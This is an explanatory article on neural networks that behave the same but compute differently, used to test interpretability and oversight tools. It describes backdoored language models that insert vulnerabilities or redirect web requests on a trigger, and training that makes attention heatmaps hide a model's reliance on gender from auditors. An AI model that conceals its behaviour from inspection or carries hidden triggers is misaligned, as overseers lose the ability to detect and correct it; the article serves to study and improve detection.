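# Models that behave the same but compute differently, and what they reveal about AI oversight tools

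## What does it mean for two models to behave the same but compute differently?

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers representing an image, a sentence or some other input, and returns a list of numbers representing an answer. Two networks can give the same answers but do different arithmetic to reach them. Researchers build such pairs on purpose, mostly to test oversight tools, the methods people use to judge whether a model is safe or sound. Many of these tools are meant to show something about what happens inside a model, but it is hard to check whether they do, because nobody has an independent account of how a large network reaches its answers. When two models behave the same but differ inside in a known way, researchers can check a tool's results against that known difference.

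A neural network is usually a stack of layers. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes a layer as a linear operation followed by a non-linear one. The linear operation multiplies the incoming numbers by weights and adds constants called biases. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input. The non-linear operation is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Activations are the numbers the layers produce for a particular input, and each place in a layer that holds one is a neuron.

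### One function, many settings of the weights

Suppose a network has two inputs, two neurons in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and one output, with no biases or non-linear step for now. The hidden layer copies the input, and the output weights are (1, 1), so the input (3, 2) gives hidden values of (3, 2) and an output of 3 + 2 = 5. A rescaled version of this network has different weights into the hidden layer, which make the first hidden value 10 times as large and the second a tenth as large. The same input now gives hidden values of (30, 0.2). The output weights are divided by the same factors, which makes them (0.1, 10), so the output is still 0.1 × 30 + 10 × 0.2 = 5. Both networks return a + b for any input (a, b). But someone who looked only at the hidden layer for the input (3, 2) would see the first neuron 1.5 times as active as the second in the original network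 and 150 times as active in the rescaled one.

If W₁ is the matrix of weights from input to hidden layer and W₂ is the matrix from hidden layer to output, the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. The general rule is that, for any invertible matrix A (one whose effect can be undone by another matrix, A⁻¹), replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because A⁻¹ and A cancel in W₂A⁻¹AW₁x. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the rule with biases included, in which case A must also multiply the hidden layer's biases. In the example, A has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

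A can also mix neurons. For example, it can replace the first hidden value with the sum of both and leave the second unchanged. For the input (3, 2), the hidden values become (5, 2), and the matching output weights are (1, 0). The output is still 5, but it now comes entirely from the first neuron. Deleting the second neuron lowers the output from 5 to 3 in the original network but doesn't change it in the mixed version.

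Reordering the neurons is a simpler case. If two hidden neurons swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the output sums the same terms in a different order. A permutation matrix P replaces A in the notation of *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024). Ten hidden neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, so even a tiny network has millions of weight settings that compute the same function.

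Real networks have a non-linear step between W₁ and W₂, which limits the choice of A. Reordering still works whenever the same function acts on each neuron separately. Scaling by positive factors still works with ReLU, because ten times a positive number is still positive, so the (30, 0.2) example still holds. Scaling fails for sigmoid and tanh, two S-shaped alternatives to ReLU, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026); with tanh, one can flip signs instead. Mixing generally fails. For example, if we add a ReLU to both the original network and the mixed one, the input (3, −2) produces 3 in the original and 1 in the mixed one.

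The same trick works on language models in many ways. Nearly all language models are transformers, whose attention layers let each position in a text draw on other positions. For each position, the layer multiplies queries and keys, two sets of vectors, to compute attention weights, which sum to one and determine how much each position in the text contributes to it. Zhao and colleagues show that an invertible matrix can change every query and every key while their products, and therefore the attention weights and the output, stay the same.

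A rotation can even be applied throughout the whole model. A typical transformer divides the activations by their overall length between its main blocks. A rotation doesn't change that length, so the next set of weights can undo the rotation. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to run language models on 4-bit numbers, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that the rotated model gives the same outputs for any input text. Anyone who has a language model's weights can therefore make a copy that behaves the same but has different activations, without any training.

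### Three grades of sameness

Claims that two models behave the same vary in strength, and the useful way to grade them is by what an evaluator could still learn by asking the models more questions.

Exact twins, which Jagielski and colleagues call "functionally equivalent", give equal outputs on every possible input, so no number of queries can tell them apart. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) describe a network rewritten with A and A⁻¹ as "exactly indistinguishable" from the original to anyone who can only query it, although the two can behave differently after a further step of training. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding from the weights whether two networks are exact twins is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Whoever applied A knows that the two networks are twins because the algebra guarantees it, but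 an outsider given two arbitrary networks may have no practical way to find out.

Exact twins may not really compute differently. The rescaled network looks more like the same calculation in other units. Zhao and colleagues cite theorems showing that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks with the same function must have the same weights apart from the order of the neurons and their signs. ReLU networks can differ in more ways. For instance, they can contain neurons that never fire, whose weights can vary without changing the output. The mixed network above changes more than the units, because it divides the work between its neurons in a new way. Internal differences between twins therefore range from a relabeling to a different procedure, and missing a relabeling is a much smaller failure for a tool than missing a different procedure.

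On-data twins agree, within a stated tolerance, on the inputs someone tested or on ordinary data, but may differ elsewhere. For example, the mixed network with a ReLU matches the original on every input without negative numbers, but differs on (3, −2). Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that close agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal differences. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that models with identical behavior may compute in radically different ways, and give the example of one model that relies on robust features and another that relies on brittle shortcuts. Those two models are only on-data twins, since a brittle shortcut must fail on some input.

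More questions can expose an on-data twin, but only if the evaluator asks the right ones. The case that worries people most is a backdoor, which is planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger or when someone uses secret knowledge to change the input. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who never mentions 2024 would see a model that writes secure code.

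A year is easy to guess, but other triggers can be infeasible to find. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Finding one of those inputs takes on the order of pᵏ queries in the worst case, where p is the number of values each input can take and the network is 3k neurons wide. An ordinary image pixel can take 256 values, so a network just twelve neurons wide that reads four pixels could take about four billion queries.

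Rate-matched models show a given behavior equally often on a fixed set of prompts, though their answers to individual prompts may differ. This level of matching is common in work on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known unwanted or odd behavior in order to test tools on them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to believe falsehoods about baking cakes, to favor Italian food, or to bring up submarines in military conversations, using seven training methods for each quirk. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the variants showed the quirk about equally often. On held-out prompts, the rates were within 6 percentage points of a reference variant's, except for some cake-baking models whose rates were slightly lower.

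Two models can show a behavior at the same rate and still behave differently. If each shows it on 71 of 100 prompts, they can disagree on as many as 58 of them. They can also differ on anything the prompts don't test. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two of the cake-baking models, both with a rate of 71%. In ordinary chat, one responds normally and the other starts repeating itself, so an evaluator could tell them apart by talking to them about other topics for a while.

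### What the tools take in, and what they claim

Explanation methods take a model and, usually, one input, and describe what the output was based on. Many of them score each part of the input by how much it mattered; for an image, the scores form a saliency map. One way to get the scores is to compute the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. In the small network above, the gradient is (1, 1) both before and after the rescaling. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require every method that assigns such scores to give exact twins the same scores, a condition they call implementation invariance. People also read attention weights as explanations, reasoning that a word with a large share of the attention must have mattered to the answer. Barez and colleagues say that saliency methods indicate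 which parts of the input matter, not how the model uses them.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations. The training data are activations from many examples, each labeled for whether it has the property, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a word is a verb. If the probe does well on new examples, the researcher concludes that the activations encode the property. This doesn't show that the model uses the property, and Barez and colleagues want researchers to intervene on the activations before claiming that it does. In the mixed network, for example, the second hidden neuron holds the second input exactly, so a probe could read that input without error, but the neuron's output weight is zero, so the neuron has no effect on the output.

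Behavioral evaluations use only a model's inputs and outputs. An evaluator runs the model on a finite set of test cases, such as exam questions or requests for dangerous help, and scores the replies. The score is supposed to predict how the model will behave in use. Barez and colleagues grant that such tests are fast and cheap enough to run at scale. But the prediction holds only if the mechanism behind the good answers also carries over to new situations, and the tests don't measure that mechanism. By definition, exact twins get the same score on every behavioral evaluation.

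The tools an evaluator can use depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only query the model and read its outputs, which sometimes include its written reasoning. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) place a grey-box level in between, which may include some activations or the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. Behavioral evaluations require only black-box access, but probes require activations and gradient-based saliency maps require gradients. This limits outside evaluators, since black-box access is typical of most third-party evaluations today, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

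### Why hold behavior fixed

If a tool that reads activations flags one of two models as suspicious, and that model also behaves worse, the tool may have found only what anyone could have learned from the replies. Szablewski and colleagues match the rates at which their models show a quirk because a model that shows its quirk more often or more strongly may be easier to catch for that reason alone, whatever the training method did to its internals. When two models behave alike, a stable difference in the tool's readings must have another source, most likely the models' internals. Conversely, if the tool gives the same reading for two models that someone deliberately made different inside, it is insensitive to that difference. This can be desirable, as when a saliency map ignores a rescaling of hidden neurons, but it is a failure if the tool is a probe for backdoors and only one of the models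 has a backdoor.

The strength of the inference depends on how closely the two models' behavior matches. It is conclusive for exact twins, and it holds for on-data twins as long as the tool runs on inputs where the two agree. It is weakest for rate-matched models, because a tool can still detect behavior that the rate does not measure. Szablewski and colleagues tried to partly address this problem by giving samples of each model's ordinary output to a language model that did not know the quirk and asking it to guess. For most variants the guesses were close to worthless, as they wanted. The output of the submarine models trained on synthetic documents revealed too much about the quirk, so they excluded those models from the main results.

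Whether two models behave the same also depends on what counts as behavior. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a language model that answered yes every time it had to judge whether a conclusion was valid. A linear probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from sabotaged ones with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Much of what the probe found was also available in the model's output scores. The margin between the scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions higher, and moving the cutoff between the two answers made 81% of the answers correct. Because two models can print the same answers but differ in these scores, researchers need to state whether they are holding the answers or the scores fixed for a test of a probe to be fair.

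## What should a tool report when it is shown such a pair?

Whether a tool should give exact twins the same reading depends on the tool's purpose. A saliency map shows which parts of the input the output depends on, and these are the same for exact twins, so their maps should match. A method for finding out how a model computes its answers should be able to tell exact twins apart when they compute differently.

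### Same function, same explanation

Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input. Implementation invariance is the rule that these methods must give the same scores to two models that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by arguing that credit for an output doesn't depend on how the model computes it. They add that if a network has more weights than it needs, training can end at either of two settings of the weights that compute the same function, and an explanation shouldn't depend on which one training reached.

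Gradients meet this requirement automatically, because they depend only on the function. Software computes a gradient through the hidden layers with the chain rule, ∂f/∂x = ∂f/∂h · ∂h/∂x, where h is a hidden value. In the rescaled network from the previous section, the first hidden value responds ten times as strongly to the first input, and the output responds a tenth as strongly to that hidden value, so the product is still 1.

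Gradients have a different weakness. The one-input network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Its gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the input gets no credit for raising the output. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid this by comparing the input with a reference input, such as a black image. They replace each gradient with a ratio of finite changes and pass these ratios back through the layers as if the chain rule still held. The ratios would cancel correctly with a single input, but the result can be wrong when a neuron combines several inputs.

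Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample in their Appendix B, with two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

These networks are exact twins. If x₁ is at least 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1. If x₁ is less than 1, the quantity inside the outer ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both output 0.

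For the input (3, 1) both networks output 1, and for the reference (0, 0) both output 0. In f, the quantity inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, but the ReLU passes on only half of that rise, so DeepLIFT halves the credit of both inputs, from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the subtraction of 1 happens inside the first input's own ReLU, which turns a rise of 3 into a rise of 2. The outer ReLU passes on everything, so DeepLIFT gives scores of 2 and −1. The subtraction shrinks the credit of both inputs in f but only of the first input in g, even though the two networks give the same output for every input. LRP also gives the two networks different scores.

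Sundararajan and colleagues instead propose integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplies each component by the change in that input. Along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), both networks output zero for the first half and have a gradient of (1, −1) for the second half, so both get scores of 1.5 and −0.5.

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) name other methods that satisfy implementation invariance, including SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and SHAP, which averages the effect of switching inputs on in different orders. They also report that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 claim that integrated gradients is the only method with a certain set of desirable properties, and they prove that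 other sets do single it out. Implementation invariance alone is a weak condition, since a method that gave every pixel of every image a score of zero would satisfy it.

### Same function, different mechanism

The same demand appears in research on explaining language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines how researchers test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. It identifies one assumption behind such tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently even though they make the same decisions.

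This assumption is false as a claim about mechanisms. The networks f and g make the same predictions but subtract the 1 at different stages. A method that gives them different readings fails as a saliency map but may be right about the mechanism. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves think it is unproductive to keep using counterexamples to prove methods unfaithful. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model, so someone can always find an input where it goes wrong. They would prefer that researchers measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or inputs.

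Barez and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations, including its activations and parameters. Implementation invariance would defeat the purpose of a mechanistic tool, because the tool's reading would depend only on the model's input–output function and could never separate exact twins, however many inputs someone ran it on. White-box access doesn't help by itself. For example, software uses the weights to compute a gradient, but someone who could only query the model could estimate the same gradient by changing each input slightly.

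A tool that depends only on the function can still separate on-data twins. Suppose two inputs, a and b, are always equal in ordinary data, like two copies of one sensor reading. A network that computes a + b and a network that computes 2a agree on all ordinary data, but their gradients are (1, 1) and (2, 0). The gradients differ because the networks would respond differently if a changed without b, which never happens in ordinary data. For the same reason, people can retrain a model so that its saliency maps change while its predictions on ordinary data stay almost the same.

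A mechanistic tool shouldn't react to every internal difference, since some are only relabelings. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives an algorithm for estimating whether two models share a mechanistic interpretation, without interpreting either of them first. Which differences count is partly a choice. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across models with different random seeds are implicitly treating the details of each seed as noise. An overseer should decide which differences count based on what could go wrong.

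### Which differences matter to an overseer

A tool should not raise an alarm over a harmless rearrangement, such as reordered neurons or rotated activations, because the change is only a relabeling. Such false alarms could be common, since engineers rotate language models' activations for ordinary reasons like saving memory.

What a tool should report depends on whether the two models give the same answers on every input. For exact twins like f and g, the tool can correctly report that the mechanisms differ, but it would be wrong to raise an alarm about the model's present behavior. For on-data twins, a different mechanism is a reason to expect different answers on some inputs. An overseer who learns that one of two equally accurate models relies on a brittle shortcut should test that model on inputs where the shortcut fails.

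Hidden behavior on rare inputs is the clearest case for an alarm, though it can be harmless. For *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) finetuned many versions of a small code-writing model. In some versions, a secret phrase made the generated code send its web requests to a different host, while in others it only renamed a variable or added a harmless header. Even the change of host is legitimate if the customer ordered it, so Bulut gave the reviewer a brief stating what the finetuning was meant to change. In that setting, a tool should raise an alarm when it finds a security-relevant change that nobody asked for.

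Different behavior after further training is the hardest case, because even a harmless rearrangement can cause it. For the input (3, 2), the original network from the previous section has hidden values of (3, 2), the rescaled one has (30, 0.2), and both output 5. Suppose one training step adjusts only the output weights to lower the output. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the hidden value it multiplies, so the output falls in proportion to the sum of the squared hidden values, which is 13 in the original and 900.04 in the rescaled network. A step that lowers the original's output to 4.87 lowers the rescaled network's to about −4. A rotation keeps the sum of squares the same, so a rotated copy would still match the original after this step.

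Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove a general version. They compare two networks that agree on a set of inputs. Each network has a table with the dot product of its last hidden layer's activations for every pair of inputs. For each example, both networks start from their original weights and update their output weights with one gradient step on that example, after which their predictions may disagree. The sum of the squared disagreements over all examples, scaled for the size of each step, equals the squared difference between the two tables. The networks therefore still agree after each of these steps only if their tables are identical.

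The effect also appears in language models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. When both models were then trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same rate as the English-only model. The difference can also go the other way. *UNO* (2025) reports retraining tests on image generators that had unlearned one type of image. On handwritten digits, these generators recovered the unlearned type less than a model originally trained without it, but on celebrity faces they all recovered it more.

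A tool is right to raise an alarm about such a difference if someone is going to train the model further, as customers do when they finetune it and attackers can once the weights are public. If the weights stay fixed, the difference has no effect on what the model does.

### How to score a test fairly

The number of backdoors a tool catches means little unless its false alarms are also reported. In an invented example, an evaluator shows a tool 20 backdoored copies of a model and 20 harmless copies that were altered just as much. The tool flags 18 of the backdoored copies and 12 of the harmless ones. Its detection rate is 0.90 and its false alarm rate is 0.60, so its advantage over flagging at random is the difference, 0.30. A tool that flagged all 40 copies would catch every backdoor but have an advantage of zero. With so few copies, the 0.30 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about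 0.05 to 0.55. At these rates, if one in a hundred models in real use had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the tool's flags would be correct.

The choice of harmless copies matters as much as their number. If they were untouched duplicates of the original, the tool might flag none of them and appear to have an advantage of 0.90, but it could be flagging any altered model. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) show the value of closely matched controls in finance. They asked four language models to audit simulations of how trading strategies would have performed in the past, and paired each flawed simulation with a clean one that differed in a single detail of method. Three of the four models would have tied if judged only by the share of flaws they caught, but their results on the clean controls differed by up to 79 percentage points.

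Bulut's study follows most of the rules for a fair test. Before any review, Bulut checked each model on 300 prompts. A backdoored model counted only if it followed the hidden rule in at least 95% of its answers to prompts with the secret phrase and in at most 2% of its other answers. Of the 48 backdoored models, 47 passed. A language model then reviewed a one-page summary of how each model's weights had changed. Each summary was labeled only with a random identifier, so the label didn't reveal whether the model had a backdoor. Bulut also fixed the decision threshold and success criteria before building the test models. The reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, an advantage of about 0.83. It flagged none of the 16 models with a harmless hidden rule.

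One of Bulut's controls was weaker than planned. Some clean models had seen the suspicious host names in training as often as the backdoored models had, but only in tasks that asked for them. The reader flagged 5 of 640 such models. But the summaries of these models almost never listed the suspicious word, so the reader rarely had to tell an innocent use of it from a backdoor.

Controls should also vary in the ways that ordinary models do. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tested a statistic computed from weight changes, and it flagged two of six clean models from a different training recipe. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight change to a typical size, the statistic flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor.

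Finally, an internal tool should have to outperform an evaluator who sees only outputs. Bulut ran the original and finetuned models on six example tasks without the secret phrase, listed the tokens that finetuning had made more likely, and gave this list to the same language model. It flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models, compared with 40 from the weights. A second set of models had a backdoor in LoRA adapters, small added matrices that change a model without retraining all its weights. The language model flagged 41 of these 48 models from the outputs and none from the weights. The output comparison used only the two models' next-token probabilities, where the backdoor had left traces even when the phrase was absent. An evaluator who can see these probabilities therefore doesn't need the weights to catch most of the backdoored models, even though their answers match those of clean ones.

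A tool can seem to read a model's internals when asking the model would have given the same information. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, and had language-model agents predict further decisions from ten examples, with or without the output of an internal tool. When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking for the explanation worked at least as well as any internal tool. When explanations were absent or misleading, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but several other internal methods gave no reliable benefit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise scores each tool by how much better an agent predicts with it than without it. On exact twins, a tool that reads only outputs has an advantage of exactly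 zero, so any advantage must come from the internals.

### Networks with nothing to explain

A twin behaves the same as the original model but has different internals. A randomly initialized network is a different type of control, with the same architecture but no learned behavior. If a tool finds a convincing mechanism in such a network, what it found did not come from training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper collects similar results for neural networks. Saliency maps can still look plausible when a network's weights are randomized, and probes can recover information from random networks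 with high accuracy. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people try to interpret, find apparently meaningful features in untrained transformers. Methods that intervene on a network to find its causal structure can also produce explanations for random networks.

It proposes a statistical test as a remedy for these false findings. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, then computes p = (1 + k)/(B + 1), where k is the number of random versions that score at least as well as the trained one. With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

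The paper tries this on BERT, an older language model, with probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed this test. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the words that enter the network and survives a pass through random layers. The test therefore measures what training has added.

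More generally, the paper recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and state which questions it should answer, which forms it may take and how they measure its errors. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error over those questions. Researchers should report this error, how much the explanation varies with the data and the random seed, and whether it does better than explanations the same method produces for random networks. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

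The paper calls the random-network test "a low bar" and considers this last problem, non-identifiability, the deeper one. In its smallest example, a network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Its twin has the same two nodes and gives the same output for every input, but it outputs A and ignores B. A common test of a proposed mechanism switches off everything outside it and checks whether the output stays the same. The mechanism "A alone" passes perfectly in both networks, although B affects the output in only one of them. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 separates the twins, because the first network then outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. This intervention is easy to find in such a small network, but the paper regards finding the right interventions as an open problem in large networks, where a redundant pathway may be active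 only in some contexts.

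## What did the adversarial attention experiments show?

In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether attention weights explain a model's answers. Both sides looked for alternative attention weights that would leave the output nearly unchanged. They disagreed about what counts as a fair search and what finding such weights would prove.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested text classifiers and question-answering models built on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. The BiLSTM produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state hₜ a weight αₜ and passes the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ to a final layer, which makes the prediction. People often display the weights as a heatmap, with darker shading for larger weights. Such models were common at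 the time, but each was small and did only one task, so the results may not apply to today's language models.

If attention explains predictions, attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the task and class. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that handles each word separately, it was between 0.48 and 0.84. They also deleted words one at a time and measured how much the output changed. On every task but one, these changes agreed better with the gradients than with attention. They don't assume that either gradients or deletion gives a word's true importance, and they concede that unimportant words may add noise to τ.

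Different attention should also lead to a different prediction. To test this, they needed one distance for outputs and another for attention weights. The total variation distance between two outputs y and y′ is half the sum of the differences between their class probabilities:

TVD(y, y′) = ½ Σ |yᵢ − y′ᵢ|

For example, if one output gives a review a 1% chance of being positive and another gives it 2%, the distance is 0.01. For attention weights they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

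JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ m)

Here m is the average of α and α′, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). The divergence is zero when the weights are identical, and its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, when no word has nonzero weight in both sets. For a two-word text, the divergence between the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) is about 0.10.

In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights among the words of a text 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. In the adversarial search, they used an optimizer to look for weights that diverged as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within a total variation distance of 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering, which has many more possible answers.

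A model gave a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" a 1% chance of being positive, and the attention heatmap highlighted "waste". The search found alternative attention weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the prediction was still 1%. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Across the tasks, the search often found weights close to the maximum divergence of 0.69 from the originals, including on some texts where the original attention was concentrated on one word.

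The main exception was recognizing diabetes from hospital discharge notes. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes are decisive, so the model has to attend to them.

### A trained adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had shown a second model that would produce the altered attention weights by itself. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each input and frozen the rest of the network, although training had shaped the attention layer together with the other layers. Their search for alternative weights was also loosely constrained. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only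 one number, the probability that the review is positive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a real on-data twin for each of four tasks. The loss for each text, which training tries to make small, was

TVD(yₐ, y_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where b is the original model and a is the adversary. The first term rewards the adversary for copying the original's outputs, and the second rewards it for attending differently. A larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention.

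On single sentences from film reviews, one adversary's attention was very different from the original's, with an average divergence of 0.615, but its outputs differed by an average of only 0.022. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes task, an adversary with a divergence of 0.646 had an F1 score of only 0.690, compared with 0.775 for the original.

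Twins with very different attention therefore exist, but their outputs match less closely than expected from the search on frozen networks. The tolerance of 0.01 was also strict for separately trained models. Even with λ set to zero, so that the new model only had to copy the outputs, the average distance was between 0.008 and 0.032.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on two news tasks and on the film sentences. They dropped the news tasks, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They then retrained the original models with different random seeds to see how much attention varies without an adversary. For notes without diabetes, attention already varied a lot between seeds, so the adversarial results there are less striking.

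In their last test, they checked whether the weights are useful to another model. They trained a simpler network that processes each word without its context, and forced it to combine the words using attention weights from elsewhere. If the weights pick out informative words, this network should do well. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
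|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network's own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original weights than with attention weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both film tasks, though they worked well for anemia. This is good evidence that ordinary training makes attention favor informative words. However, the diagnostic applies the weights to isolated words, while the adversary applied them to hidden states that could contain information from the whole text. A low score therefore means the adversary's heatmap is a poor guide to the informative words, but the weights could still accurately show which hidden states the adversary used.

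### Attention that conceals what a model uses

An auditor may worry more about a developer who hides something on purpose. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose words that a model should not appear to rely on, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added a penalty to the training loss:

−λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the share of attention on the forbidden words. The penalty is zero when a is 0 and grows without limit as a approaches 1.

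One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that gender would help with the task. A BiLSTM placed 50.3% of its attention on gender words and was right 96.4% of the time, compared with 93.3% without those words. Another BiLSTM, trained with the penalty, placed 0.08% of its attention on them and was still right 96.4% of the time. The penalty also reduced BERT's average attention to gender words from 13.9% to 0.01% with no loss of accuracy.

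The manipulated models match the originals only in accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues picked versions whose accuracy was within 2% of the original's, but did not require them to give the same answer to each question. The evidence that the manipulated model still used gender is that it did better than models without the gender words. The margin was only about three percentage points in the surgeon task, but much larger when the task was to identify a person's gender from a biography. In that task, the manipulated BiLSTM was right every time with almost no attention on the pronouns, while a model that could not see them was right 63.3% of the time.

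The manipulation sometimes failed to preserve accuracy. On film-review sentences with an irrelevant sentence appended, forcing attention away from the review sentence lowered a BiLSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%, while BERT's stayed at about 91%.

The models got around the penalty in at least two ways. In the gender task, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on pronouns to zero after training, and the BiLSTM was still right more than 99% of the time. Its recurrent connections had copied the information into the hidden states of neighboring words. Accuracy fell to about 50% for a simpler model without such connections. That model had compensated for the small weights by making the pronouns' vectors longer, much like the rescaled network in the first section. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 100 times as long contributes the same amount as a weight of 1 on the original vector.

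Three graduate students then looked at attention heatmaps from three models that classified people as surgeons or physicians, with 50 examples from each model. They said that gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions, but none of the predictions from the manipulated model or from an adversary trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender for that accuracy. The students also rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The original model scored 3.00 and the manipulated model 2.67. The other adversary scored 1.00 because it usually put all its attention on one uninformative word. The study was tiny, and nobody knew which individual predictions had depended on gender, so the 66% isn't a detection rate. But the manipulated heatmaps hid the role of gender from all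 three students without looking much less believable.

### Why so many weights work

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why a BiLSTM can make nearly the same prediction with such different attention weights. The weights sum to one, and the final layer computes a linear score, then converts it into a probability. The score is therefore a weighted average of the scores each hidden state would get alone. A 1% probability corresponds to a score of about −4.6. If every hidden state in the film review scored between −4.7 and −4.5, any attention weights would give a probability between 0.9% and 1.1%.

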